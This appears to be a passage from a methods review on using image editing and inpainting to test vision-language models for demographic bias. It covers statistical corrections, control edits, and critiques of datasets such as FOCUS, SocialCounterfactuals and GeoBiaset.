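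Repainting adds variance to the scores within a matched set. To estimate this noise variance and subtract it, a researcher needs at least two edits of the same group in each scene. If they make every version with two seeds, half the average squared difference between the two scores for each version estimates the noise variance. They can subtract this from the average variance within sets that use one image per group. This correction works for an average variance but not directly for Lui and colleagues' median standard deviation.

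### Counting source images, not edited copies

Lui and colleagues tested 24,000 images of only 6,000 scenes, and Chen and colleagues' 480 images came from 48 photographs. Edited copies of one photograph share its lighting, clothes and setting, so the gaps measured on them tend to be similar. A researcher who treats these gaps as independent will be too confident in the result.

The standard error should therefore treat each source image as one observation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which works equally well for two versions of the same scenes:

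$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(D_i-\bar D\right)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of source images. If each source image has several pairs, the researcher first averages their differences to get a single $D_i$.

Suppose each of 200 photographs has ten pairs, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, and differences from the same photograph have a correlation of 0.5. Treating all 2,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.0045 for the mean difference. The correct standard error is 0.0105, because the correlation multiplies the variance of the mean by $1+(10-1)\times 0.5 = 5.5$. The 2,000 pairs contain about as much information as 364 independent ones.

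For win rates and other scores without a simple formula, the researcher can use a bootstrap that resamples whole photographs. With Chen and colleagues' dataset, the researcher draws 48 photographs at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten versions of each. The researcher then recalculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Chen and colleagues resampled separately within each occupation, so every resample had the same mix of jobs. With only eight photographs per occupation, an interval for a single job is fairly rough. Lui and colleagues' regressions also allowed for correlation within each set of images.

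Standard software can do this. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups of related answers for the same reason. Even so, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Even a correct interval leaves open how much of the gap the editing created.

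### Splitting the measured gap into its parts

The measured gap is the effect of the target attribute plus the effect of everything else that changed. If the effects add up, this is

$$\bar D = \tau + \sum_k \beta_k\,\Delta x_k + u.$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect of the target attribute. $\Delta x_k$ is the difference between the two groups' images in some other trait, such as how often people smile, and $\beta_k$ is how much that trait changes the VLM's score. The last term, $u$, contains every unmeasured change.

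The answers alone give only the total, so to estimate $\tau$ the researcher needs either more images or measurements of what else changed. Comparing against same-group edits removes from $u$ the side effects common to every edit. The researcher can also use ratings of smiles, age or clothing to estimate the terms in the sum, but neither method removes all of $u$.

### What a same-group edit can show

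A same-group edit keeps the person's apparent group, so it should ideally leave the VLM's answer unchanged. Causal theory has a formal version of this idea. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) lists three properties that a correct editing model must have. Effectiveness means that the edit produces the requested trait. Composition means that setting a trait to the value it already has changes nothing. Reversibility means, roughly, that changing a trait and then changing it back restores the original image.

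*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) turns composition and reversibility into error measures. If $\mathcal{F}(x, a, b)$ is the edit of image $x$ from trait value $a$ to $b$, they are

$$\text{Comp} = \lVert x - \mathcal{F}(x,a,a)\rVert_1, \qquad \text{Rev} = \lVert x - \mathcal{F}(\mathcal{F}(x,a,b),b,a)\rVert_1.$$

Both measure differences between pixels. Comparing the VLM's scores for the two images is more useful in a bias test, because a small change in pixels may affect the answer more than a large one.

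However, *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image scores perfectly on composition and reversibility. An instruction editor may return nearly the same photograph when asked to make a white man look like a white man, but redraw his whole face when asked for a Black man. The same-group edit would then miss most of the side effects. Inpainting at full strength avoids this because the model has to draw a new face in either case. With an instruction editor, the researcher should at least check that both edits changed the pixels inside the face by similar amounts.

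The closest published example for VLMs is a study of objects, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026). It used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove objects from 500 images, then asked the same editor to leave the images as they were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probabilities of a VLM's answers shifted by an average of 0.035 when the editor had nothing to change and by 0.061 more when it removed an object (95% interval for the difference, 0.042 to 0.081). Object removal clearly had its own effect, but editing without removing anything caused a shift more than a third as large as the total shift with removal.

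In text, this kind of control has cast doubt on a published finding that language models recommend different pain treatment for patients of different races and genders. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeated the study and also made harmless changes to the prompts. Four of the five significant demographic effects had a matching significant effect from the harmless changes, so the models may have been reacting to any change of wording. A repainted face changes far more of a VLM's input than a few reworded phrases do, so there is at least as much reason to run this control on images.

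### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 200 photographs of male managers and asks a VLM to score, from 0 to 1, how well each person would lead a team. An inpainting model repaints the face in every photograph twice, once as a man and once as a woman, with the same mask, settings and seed. The average score is 0.62 for the original photographs, 0.58 for the edits to men and 0.53 for the edits to women.

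| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original men and edited women | 0.62 − 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Original men and same-group edits | 0.62 − 0.58 | 0.04 |
| Same-group edits and edited women | 0.58 − 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Same-group edits and edited women, at equal smiling | 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.10 | 0.065 |

Comparing the women with the original photographs gives a naive gap of 0.09. But repainting a man as another man also lowers the score, by 0.04, so the editing explains almost half of this gap and leaves 0.05 unexplained.

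If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is $0.20/\sqrt{200} = 0.014$ and the 95% interval runs from 0.022 to 0.078, so the remaining gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Pairing makes this interval much narrower. With separate photographs of 200 men and 200 women, and a standard deviation of 0.25 in each group's scores, it would run from 0.001 to 0.099.

Suppose raters find that the share of edited images with a smile is 15 percentage points higher for women than for men. In a separate test, a smile adds 0.10 to the VLM's score. The extra smiles have therefore raised the women's average by 0.015, which hides part of the gap. Correcting for them increases the gap to 0.065, whereas the same-group edits reduced it.

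Another problem is that all the source photographs in this example show men. Each edited woman has a woman's face on a man's body, often with a man's haircut, and the VLM may give lower scores to people with this mismatch. The researcher can check by repeating the test with photographs of women, so that the edited men have the mismatch instead. For example, the gap in favour of men might be 0.05 with photographs of men but only 0.02 with photographs of women. If the mismatch lowers both groups' scores by the same amount and the effect of gender is the same in both collections, the mismatch accounts for 0.015 of the 0.05 gap, and the gap without it is 0.035. Those are strong assumptions, since the men and women in the photographs may also differ in their clothes and offices, but a large difference between the two results would be a clear warning that the editing may be distorting the result.

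### Adjusting for traits that also changed

The correction for smiling depends on a good estimate of how much a smile adds. Comparing people who smile with people who don't is risky, because they may differ in other ways. It is better to change only the smile in each face. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) did something similar with synthetic faces, varying pose, lighting, expression and age one at a time. Pose and expression affected the face recognition models in that study more than age and lighting did. But a smile edit can have side effects too, and the study reports that its method sometimes changed attributes other than the intended one.

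The researcher also has to measure how often each group smiles, because the prompt doesn't reliably show this. Balakrishnan and colleagues had people annotate the edited faces so that their analysis could use what viewers saw. Errors in such labels make the correction too small. If raters mislabel 20% of smiling faces and 20% of the others, they will measure a true difference of 15 percentage points as 9. The adjusted gap in the example would then be 0.059 instead of 0.065, even with a perfect estimate of what a smile adds.

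The same trait may also matter more for one group. If a smile adds 0.10 to a woman's score but only 0.02 to a man's, the gap between them is 0.08 smaller when everyone smiles than when nobody does. No single number then describes the gap, so the researcher should report the results for smiling and unsmiling faces separately. It is simpler to keep only the sets in which the expressions match, as Chen and colleagues did in one of their checks, but this discards data and can leave an unusual selection of scenes.

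The adjustment should leave out some traits. If the researcher meant to change hair along with the face, adjusting for hair length removes part of the effect they wanted to measure. Adjusting for the VLM's own trait ratings is worse. If the model rates women as less confident and therefore as worse leaders, comparing men and women with equal confidence ratings would remove the bias that the test was looking for. Ratings from people are safer, but they can contain the same kind of stereotype if, for example, raters see a serious woman as colder than an equally serious man.

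Adjustment also leaves every unmeasured change in $u$. These changes can be large, as they were in Datta and colleagues' faces after matching on mouth openness.

### How much inpainting changes a caption

The drop of 0.04 for same-group edits is invented, but *How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (Yashwante, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026) measured how captions change in practice when an inpainting model tries to restore part of an image without altering it. The researchers removed, blurred or coarsened the centre of 4,000 Flickr photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 or 3 then filled in the damaged area, with a human-written caption of the original photograph as the prompt. Three captioning models described the results.

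After Stable Diffusion 1.5 filled in images whose centre had been removed, a model's captions of those images matched the human captions with an F1 score of 0.40 for nouns, 0.33 for verbs and 0.16 for adjectives, where 1 is a perfect match. Inpainting may not account for all of the mismatch, because people and models often describe the same photograph in different words. Yashwante and colleagues report no F1 score for captions of the undamaged photographs, so their results don't show how much of the mismatch inpainting caused.

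Another of their results does have this baseline. They measured how similar in meaning the models' captions were to the human ones before and after inpainting, and the table shows the change.

| Inpainting model and damage | BLIP | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, centre removed | −2.8% | −4.1% | −4.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2, centre removed | −0.6% | −2.8% | −3.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3, centre removed | −17.9% | −24.6% | −29.5% |
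| Stable Diffusion 3, centre coarsened | +1.2% | 0.0% | −1.1% |

The effect was usually small, but it depended heavily on the set-up. The large drops for Stable Diffusion 3 may come more from the settings than from the model. The researchers lowered its edit strength to 0.6 because higher values either overwrote large parts of the image or left the damaged area blank.

The masks also make this a harsher test than most bias tests, because they covered a fixed area in the middle of the photograph and often hid much of the main subject. A mask around a face hides less of the scene. The inpainting model often had to fill in the missing part without seeing who or what had been there, and in one example "a man in a blue shirt" became "a woman in a blue shirt". Of the 100 captions that overlapped least with the human ones, 85 got the main subjects wrong or described them too vaguely, including errors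 of gender, age and number. On a sample of 50 photographs, masks that followed the outline of an object gave more accurate fills and better captions than the fixed area did, although 50 is too few to say by how much.

Across the study's nine combinations of model and damage, the average squared pixel error predicted caption quality very well, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.95. SSIM, a similarity score that researchers often use to check edits, had correlations close to zero. A high SSIM score is therefore weak evidence that an edit won't affect a VLM's answer.

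Yashwante and colleagues used captions to show that inpainting can change a VLM's output even when nobody asks for a change. They did not compare groups of people, so their results don't show whether this happens more for Black people than for white people, or for women than for men. Finding out would require same-group edits of every group in the test.

### Repeating the edits with other seeds

Making several versions of each edit with different seeds shows how much the gap depends on the faces that the generator happens to draw. If the gap really differs between scenes with variance $\omega^2$ and the choice of seed adds variance $\nu^2$, the average gap over $n$ scenes with $R$ seeds each has variance

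$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\nu^2}{R}\right).$$

In the worked example, the paired differences had a variance of $0.20^2 = 0.04$. If half of this comes from the seeds, using five seeds per photograph would narrow the 95% interval from 0.022–0.078 to 0.029–0.071. An unlimited number of seeds would narrow it only to 0.030–0.070, which the researcher could also get from 400 photographs with one seed each. Once there are a few seeds per photograph, collecting more photographs usually helps more than adding seeds.

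Chen and colleagues asked the VLM some of their questions several times, with random variation in the answers. This measures how consistent the VLM is about the same picture. Checking whether another edit of the same person would have led to a different answer requires repeating the edit as well.

### Repeating the edits with another inpainting model

Extra seeds can't remove a change that the generator makes for one group every time, but a different inpainting model can reveal some of these errors. Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, provide a good example to follow for this check, although they removed objects instead of changing people's apparent group. To find out which objects matter most to people and VLMs when they describe a scene, they used Google's Nano Banana 2 to remove objects one at a time from 307 photographs, producing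 1,306 edited images. They then measured how much each removal changed the descriptions' meaning.

People and models often disagreed about which object in a scene was most important. When the researchers split the human descriptions into two halves, the halves agreed in 73% of scenes, while the 19 VLMs agreed with people in only 57% to 65%. The models also reacted more strongly than people did to the removal of large objects and less strongly to the removal of people.

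The editing could have caused these differences, so Wen and colleagues repeated all 1,306 removals with MAT, an older inpainting model that works on a different principle, and ran all 19 VLMs again. MAT sometimes leaves visible flaws, but the models still agreed with people significantly less than people agreed with each other. The models' stronger reaction to large objects and weaker reaction to people also remained. This is strong evidence that the findings don't depend on how Nano Banana 2 fills gaps. But both inpainting models used the same masks, so this check would not reveal an error in the masks.

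The researchers also checked whether removing a large object changed more of the surrounding picture, and whether VLMs might be reacting to those changes. They measured the difference between the original and edited pixels outside a slightly enlarged mask. Background preservation was only weakly correlated with object size (−0.17), with slightly more change around larger objects. They then compared how strongly these changes were related to the descriptions from people and from each VLM. Only one of the 19 models, GPT-5.4 nano, differed significantly from people, and its relationship was weaker than theirs. Changes outside the mask therefore do not explain why the models were more sensitive to size.

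A bias researcher can adapt this check by testing whether the gap in each matched set grows with the amount of unwanted change. If the gap between the Black and white versions is just as large in the sets with the best-preserved backgrounds, changes to the background are unlikely to be causing it. The same comparison works for differences in age or expression inside the mask. The check only detects changes that vary from set to set, so it would miss a slight blur that affected every Black version equally.

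Swapping the inpainting model is also less conclusive in a bias test than it was for Wen and colleagues. Two generators are unlikely to make the same mistake when they fill the space behind a removed lamp, but both may have learned from web images in which women smile more than men. They could then add the same smiles and produce the same false gap. Agreement between them is therefore evidence mainly against flaws specific to one generator. Disagreement is more informative. If one inpainting model gives a gap of 0.05 and another gives 0.01 on the same photographs, and the difference is too large to be chance, at least one figure includes an effect of the editing, and the researcher should report both.

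## What tests on edited images have found

Researchers have used matched image sets to test more than 20 models, but few of these tests used inpainting in the strict sense. Lui and colleagues did so in their 2023 test of occupations, repainting people inside a segmentation mask. The larger tests since then have mostly generated whole images or used instruction editors, which can change any pixel, so how far to trust their results depends on how the researchers checked the images afterwards.

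### Early tests with COCO and fully generated images

In 2023, Smith and colleagues changed the apparent gender of people in COCO photographs, producing 7,946 pairs of images and captions by Howard and colleagues' count. CLIP models got different bias scores on the edited images than on the originals. We would expect this if men and women in COCO appear in different settings, as Meister and colleagues had found. But flaws in the edits would also change the scores, so the difference alone doesn't show which set measures bias better.

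Howard and colleagues built SocialCounterfactuals entirely from generated images. They wrote captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor" for 260 occupations and had Stable Diffusion generate all the versions of a scene together. They kept the versions similar without a mask by using Prompt-to-Prompt, which shares attention maps between them. These maps link each word of the caption to parts of the image. Sharing the maps for more steps keeps the versions more alike but can prevent the person from changing enough, so they generated 100 candidate sets for each group of captions, with varying amounts of sharing, and filtered them.

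For sets that varied race and gender, 7,936 of 104,000 candidates, or about 8%, remained after filtering. The researchers examined 100 sets of 12 images each. Before the last filter, which used CLIP to check that the race and gender were visible, 90.8% of the images matched their captions, and 97.5% did afterward. If the remaining errors were spread at random, about a quarter of the sets would still contain at least one wrong image. The researchers checked only what the captions mentioned, so they did not measure how often clothes or expressions differed.

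Howard and colleagues then gave six CLIP-type models a neutral phrase, such as "a doctor", and looked at the 12 images that each model ranked highest. Their score, MaxSkew, depends on the most over-represented of the 12 groups. If $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the top images, then

$$\text{MaxSkew} = \max_g \,\ln\frac{p_g}{1/12}.$$

On a held-out fifth of the occupations, the average MaxSkew was 1.02 for CLIP, 0.98 for FLAVA and 1.40 for a model called ALIP. A model that picked 12 images at random from a large balanced pool would average about 1.0, because it would usually pick two or three from some group. CLIP and FLAVA are therefore no more skewed than random choice, although ALIP is. The researchers nevertheless conclude that all six models are significantly skewed.

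The results for single occupations have the same weakness. For doctors, CLIP's top 12 included no Black women, but a random choice of 12 would miss any given group about 35% of the time. The other models' rankings were more skewed. OpenCLIP mostly ranked Asian men highest, and three others favored Indian men.

Training on the generated images provides stronger evidence that they capture real associations. Fine-tuning CLIP on the race and gender sets lowered its average MaxSkew from 1.02 to 0.77 for occupations outside the training data. MaxSkew also fell on two collections of real photographs, from 0.269 to 0.219 and from 0.323 to 0.283. In a 2025 follow-up, Howard and other colleagues used this kind of set to study larger VLMs that answer in text.

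### Face edits in 48 workplace photographs

At the ACL conference in July 2026, Chen and colleagues presented the most closely checked test of how VLMs judge people. They chose eight photographs for each of six occupations: CEO, doctor, cook, nurse, teacher and lawyer. Nano Banana Pro, an instruction-based image editor from Google, made ten versions of each photograph, showing a man and a woman from each of five racial groups. The resulting dataset, FOCUS, has 480 images. The researchers used it to test five VLMs on a set of three tasks called REFLECT.

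The researchers used a long instruction rather than a mask to tell the editor to change only the face and keep the clothes, pose, expression and approximate age. The instruction also let hairstyles and accessories change where necessary to make the face look natural, so the edits are not strictly limited to the face.

All 480 images are edits, including the version that shows the person's original group, although an instruction editor may barely change that one.

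The average pixel difference was smaller outside the face (0.022) than inside it (0.141), but the area outside is much larger. If the face fills a tenth of the image, the changes outside it add up to more than those inside. Chen and colleagues give only overall averages, so we can't tell whether the clothes or background changed more for some groups than for others.

### Choosing between two versions

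In the first REFLECT task, a VLM sees two versions of a photograph and chooses the person who seems to have the higher income, seems more educated, or would be more comfortable to approach for directions. The choices favoured men for income and women for approachability. White men often won the income comparisons, while Black women lost to most other groups, often almost every time.

The ten groups form 45 pairs. The table shows the share of these pairs in which one group won more than 90% of the comparisons.

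| Model | Income | Education | Comfort approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 63% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-VL | 59% | 16% | 28% |

The models also largely agreed on which groups won the income comparisons, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.91. They agreed less on education (0.32 to 0.82) and on whom to approach (0.49 to 0.71). The sample for the approach question was also less even, because refusals and inconsistent answers removed more comparisons for some races than for others, with a difference of about 11%.

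No single photograph accounts for these results. When the researchers left out one photograph at a time, the gender and race effects each kept the same direction in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question.

The wording of the question is a bigger problem. The prompt describes an academic study of stereotypes and asks the model to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements are stereotyped. A model that reports a stereotype is following the instruction. The lopsided income choices are good evidence that the edited faces trigger stereotypes in the model, but weak evidence that it would act on them. Using four photographs, the researchers tried three descriptions of how the two images were related. The choices were nearly the same each time, but all three prompts kept the instruction about society's judgements.

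### Judging one picture at a time

The second task avoids that problem. The VLM is given one image and picks a salary bracket or an education level, based only on the person's appearance. The fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, often gave the same answer regardless of the image, so the useful results come from the other four.

All four put men in higher salary brackets than women on average, with the largest gap for GPT-5. Most other racial groups got lower brackets than White people. The education results were less consistent. GPT-5 and Llama gave women higher levels, while Qwen gave men higher levels. In the first task, GPT-5 had tended to choose the man as more educated. Both tasks use the same 480 images, so a difference in editing can't explain the reversal.

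These gaps are less certain than the pairwise choices. When the researchers resampled the photographs, the 95% interval excluded zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question for the gender gap, and in four for the race gap.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far a group's distribution of answers is from the overall distribution. Its intervals excluded zero in all eight combinations. But this is weak evidence of a real difference, because random variation raises JSD, as it raises the variance between groups that Lum and colleagues studied. In repeated runs of the salary question, the JSD for race was 0.0166, near the bottom of its interval of 0.0148 to 0.0515, which suggests that resampling added noise to the score.

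Flipping the images left to right changed the salary bracket the VLM chose for 18% of them and the education level for 9%. It did not significantly change the differences between groups. The researchers say they flipped all 480 images, but the intervals they report fit a sample of about 80.

The researchers also compared Gemini's answers on FOCUS with its answers on VisBias, a collection of real photographs of different people in different settings. On the salary question, the JSD was about five times as high on VisBias as on FOCUS for Black people, and about 12 times as high for Middle Eastern people. We would expect this if clothes and settings add to the gaps in ordinary photographs. But the two collections also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the setting.

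### Recommending a salary

The third task is closest to a real decision. The model acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary from a job title, a short biography and a portrait. Every portrait appears with the same 50 biographies for its occupation, which gives 24,000 combinations.

Chen and colleagues conclude that disparities also persist in this task, but their significance tests support this mainly for race in one model. The table shows the p-values across all six occupations.

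| Model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | below 0.001 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5 | 0.055 | 0.349 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.470 | 0.082 |

Llama's race effect was significant in every occupation. For GPT-5, only one of 18 tests was significant, about as many as chance would produce. These tests covered race, gender and their combination in each occupation. Pooling the occupations can hide effects that point in opposite directions. Gemini, for example, showed significant race effects for cooks, nurses and teachers but not overall.

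The p-values are probably too small, because the tests treat each pairing of a photograph and a biography as a separate unit. There are only eight photographs per occupation, and an oddity in one edited face counts 50 times. This weakens the already weak evidence for gender differences in recommended pay. However, the same models clearly favoured men when they had to choose who earned more.

### Faces that don't match the body

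Chen and colleagues also checked whether a mismatch between the edited face and the body explains the gender gaps. They split the single-image results by whether the edited face had the same apparent gender as the person in the source photograph.

| Question | Gender gap, all images | Face and body match | Face and body differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.129 | 0.112 | 0.148 |
| Education | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.121 |

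They conclude that the mismatch is not the main cause, because the gaps persist where face and body match. However, splitting the images this way breaks up the matched sets. In the matching group, all the men appear in photographs that were originally of men, and all the women in photographs that were originally of women, so their clothes and settings differ too.

Suppose a man's face raises the score by $f$ and a photograph that originally showed a man raises it by $b$. If the two effects simply add up, the gaps are

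$$\text{match} = f + b, \qquad \text{differ} = f - b.$$

For salary, this gives $f = 0.130$ and $b = -0.018$. The effect of the face is then almost the same as the gap for all images, and the difference between the two groups of images comes from slightly higher ratings for the photographs that originally showed women. This check can't detect a penalty for mismatched faces that is equal for men and women, because it would cancel out in both columns. An unequal penalty could also explain why the gaps differ. The figure for all images is still the best estimate, because it includes both men and women for every photograph.

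### Repeating the edits with a second editor

All the main results come from one image editor, which might have given men or White people some other trait that raises their scores. To check, Chen and colleagues edited 12 of the photographs again with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image and repeated only the single-image questions, with three VLMs. The table shows how often the gaps from the two editors pointed in the same direction across occupations. Unrelated results would agree about half the time.

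| Model and question | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, salary | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5, education | 67% | 75% |
| Gemini, salary | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini, education | 50% | 75% |
| Qwen, salary | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen, education | 100% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues see this as initial evidence that the patterns are not artefacts of one editor. The evidence supports that conclusion for some gaps, such as GPT-5's higher salaries for men, but half of the gender results agreed no better than chance. They note that JSD differed by at most 0.074 between the editors, but that difference may not be small, since the JSD in the repeated salary runs was only 0.017 for race and 0.006 for gender.

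With two photographs per occupation, chance could easily reverse a gap, so the disagreements don't show whether the editor caused the original results. The check also leaves out the income choices, which are the clearest result in the study.

In a small pilot, the researchers made male, female and androgynous versions of 12 photographs and told the editor not to alter hair, make-up, facial hair or accessories. The salary gap between men and women was not clearly different from zero, but the gap between men and androgynous people was 0.249 (95% interval, 0.055 to 0.472). With only 36 images of each kind, these results may be due to chance. They would also fit the view that gender is a bundle of traits, with hair or make-up causing part of the gap in the main dataset.

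Even with perfect edits, 48 photographs would be a small sample. Chen and colleagues chose them by hand for clear faces and recognisable workplaces, and eight photographs can't represent all the ways a nurse or lawyer might look. They later added software developers and construction labourers, with four photographs each, and again found that the gaps differed between models. They don't treat their results as estimates of bias in ordinary photographs.

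### The same person in different settings

A 2026 dataset by Howard, Su and Fraser keeps the person the same and changes the setting. Thoughtworks, the technology company behind the dataset, describes the method in its summary *Cultural counterfactuals*. The team generated 7,200 pictures of people and collected real photographs of places without people, such as churches, mosques and homes at different income levels. For each image, they placed a person and a place side by side and gave both to FLUX.1 Kontext, an instruction editor that combined them without a mask.

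| Setting shows | Versions per set | Sets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income level | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |

The team collected over nine million responses from five open VLMs. The models recommended different salaries and rents for the same person in different settings, but the pattern varied between models. The most toxic responses concentrated on particular religions and low-income settings. Models also refused to answer more often with some backgrounds, which can make a model seem less biased because a refusal contains no toxic text.

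To check the edits, the team used CLIP to compare each image with the original person and place, and discarded it if the similarity was below 0.85 for the person or 0.75 for the place. Next, a program removed the person, and the VLM Qwen2.5-VL had to recognise the religion, country or income level from the background alone. The team re-edited images that failed, sometimes with a new photograph of the place, and kept over 98% of the data. People then reviewed samples of 100 images.

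These checks make it likely that the intended setting is visible, but they favour one of the five tested models, a smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL. Thoughtworks describes this model as one of the more culturally aware, which may be partly because the filter kept images that a closely related model could recognise.

The similarity thresholds also allow small changes in the person. If the editor gave someone a more worn jacket in a poor neighbourhood, the image could still score above 0.85, and the jacket could partly explain a lower recommended salary.

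*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) used the same dataset and checked whether the edits preserved people of some races better than others. The average CLIP similarity to the original person was 0.910 for Middle Eastern people and between 0.890 and 0.909 for the other five groups. Poorer edits of Middle Eastern people are therefore unlikely to explain the differences the paper found for them. Checking whether the edits preserve a person equally well in a mosque and a church would be more useful for the dataset's main comparison.

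### People inserted into photographs of places

In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess where a photograph was taken, instead of asking about the person in it. They chose 329 photographs without people in the foreground, 47 from each of seven regions, and used the image editor FLUX.2-klein to add one person to each, again without a mask. They made 28 versions of every photograph by varying the person's racial group (seven), gender (two) and the kind of clothing instruction (two), which gave 9,212 edited images.

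Adding a person made all seven models in the main test less accurate. GeoCLIP, a model built to locate photographs, placed 81.9% of the originals within 2,500 km of the right location but only 55.3% of the edited versions. The relative drop was 33% to 47% for the three specialised models and 16% to 25% for the four general VLMs. This drop is not by itself evidence of racial bias, because a person of any race standing in the foreground hides part of the scene.

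Comparisons between groups are more informative. When the added person was Black, GeoCLIP's guess moved into the region the researchers associated with that group in 37.1% of eligible cases. The rate was between 28.7% and 33.0% for five other groups and 16.5% for White people. These rates still need a baseline, such as how often GeoCLIP's guess moves to Africa when the added person is White. Weighting the regions by size gave a similar overall rate, so the large regions don't explain the result.

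Blurring the faces raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points for every group except White people, for whom it rose by only 1.7. When the prompt included clothes that the researchers associated with the person's group, GeoCLIP's accuracy fell by a further 15.5 points for Black people and 10.6 for East Asian people, but only 1.6 for White people. It is debatable whether this counts as bias, because the clothing lists included kimonos for East Asian people but jeans and suits for White people, and in ordinary photographs a kimono is some evidence that the picture is from Japan.

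Niccoli and colleagues state that the person's position and the background may vary between versions. Outside the area of the added person, the edited images had a structural similarity (SSIM) of only 0.677 with their sources. To test whether this mattered, the researchers covered the added person with a black shape and put an identical shape on the original photograph. GeoCLIP's accuracy was 73.4% on the covered originals and 72.7% on the covered edits. With grey shapes, the figures were 73.6% and 71.7%.

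GeoCLIP therefore lost one or two points from the background changes, despite the low SSIM. Together with the blurred faces, this comparison gives the following rough breakdown of GeoCLIP's total loss of 26.6 points.

| Cause | Points lost |
|---|---|
| The person hides part of the scene | 8.5 |
| The editor changes the background | 0.7 |
| Clothes, body and other cues apart from the face | 9.0 |
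| The face | 8.4 |

Niccoli and colleagues attribute the last two rows to demographic features, but those rows also include any distraction that a person of any group would cause. The masked comparison combines all the groups. If the editor tended to add dry soil or palm trees behind Black people, that could shift guesses towards Africa with little effect on average accuracy. Repeating the comparison for each group would show whether this happened.

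### Results that recur and results that depend on the task

The datasets differ enough in their methods that a result appearing in several of them is unlikely to come from one editing error.

| Dataset | How the versions were made | Mask | Scenes or sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lui and colleagues' test | Inpainting of the whole person | Yes | 6,000 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | Generation of all versions together | No | 13,824 |
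| FOCUS | Written instruction to change the face | No | 48 |
| Cultural Counterfactuals | Person and setting combined | No | 10,331 |
| GeoBiaset | Person added to a photograph | No | 329 |

The most consistent result is that models respond to a person's clothes and surroundings. In Cultural Counterfactuals, models recommended different salaries for the same person in different settings, and in GeoBiaset, they guessed different locations when the clothes changed. This is a good reason to use matched sets, but it also means that an image editor's unrequested changes to clothes or settings could affect the results.

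Two tests also gave similar results for doctors. In Lui and colleagues' test, the CLIP model trained on LAION-400M recognised East Asian and Indian doctors more often than Caucasian ones. In SocialCounterfactuals, OpenCLIP favoured Asian men as doctors, and three other models favoured Indian men. Only one of the tests used a mask, so errors specific to either method are unlikely to explain the similarity. But both used versions of Stable Diffusion, which might draw Asian doctors in more typical clothes or settings than other doctors.

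The direction of gender bias depends more on the question, and a single gender bias score for a model would hide this variation. In FOCUS, the same faces led models to favour men for income and women for approachability, and GPT-5's preference on education reversed when it was shown one picture instead of two. None of the three models showed a significant overall gender effect when asked what salary to offer.

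The preference for men in the income comparisons appeared in all four models, but only with one editor and a prompt that asked for society's stereotypes. A stricter test would repaint only a masked area of the same 48 photographs, restore the original pixels elsewhere, and ask about income without mentioning stereotypes.
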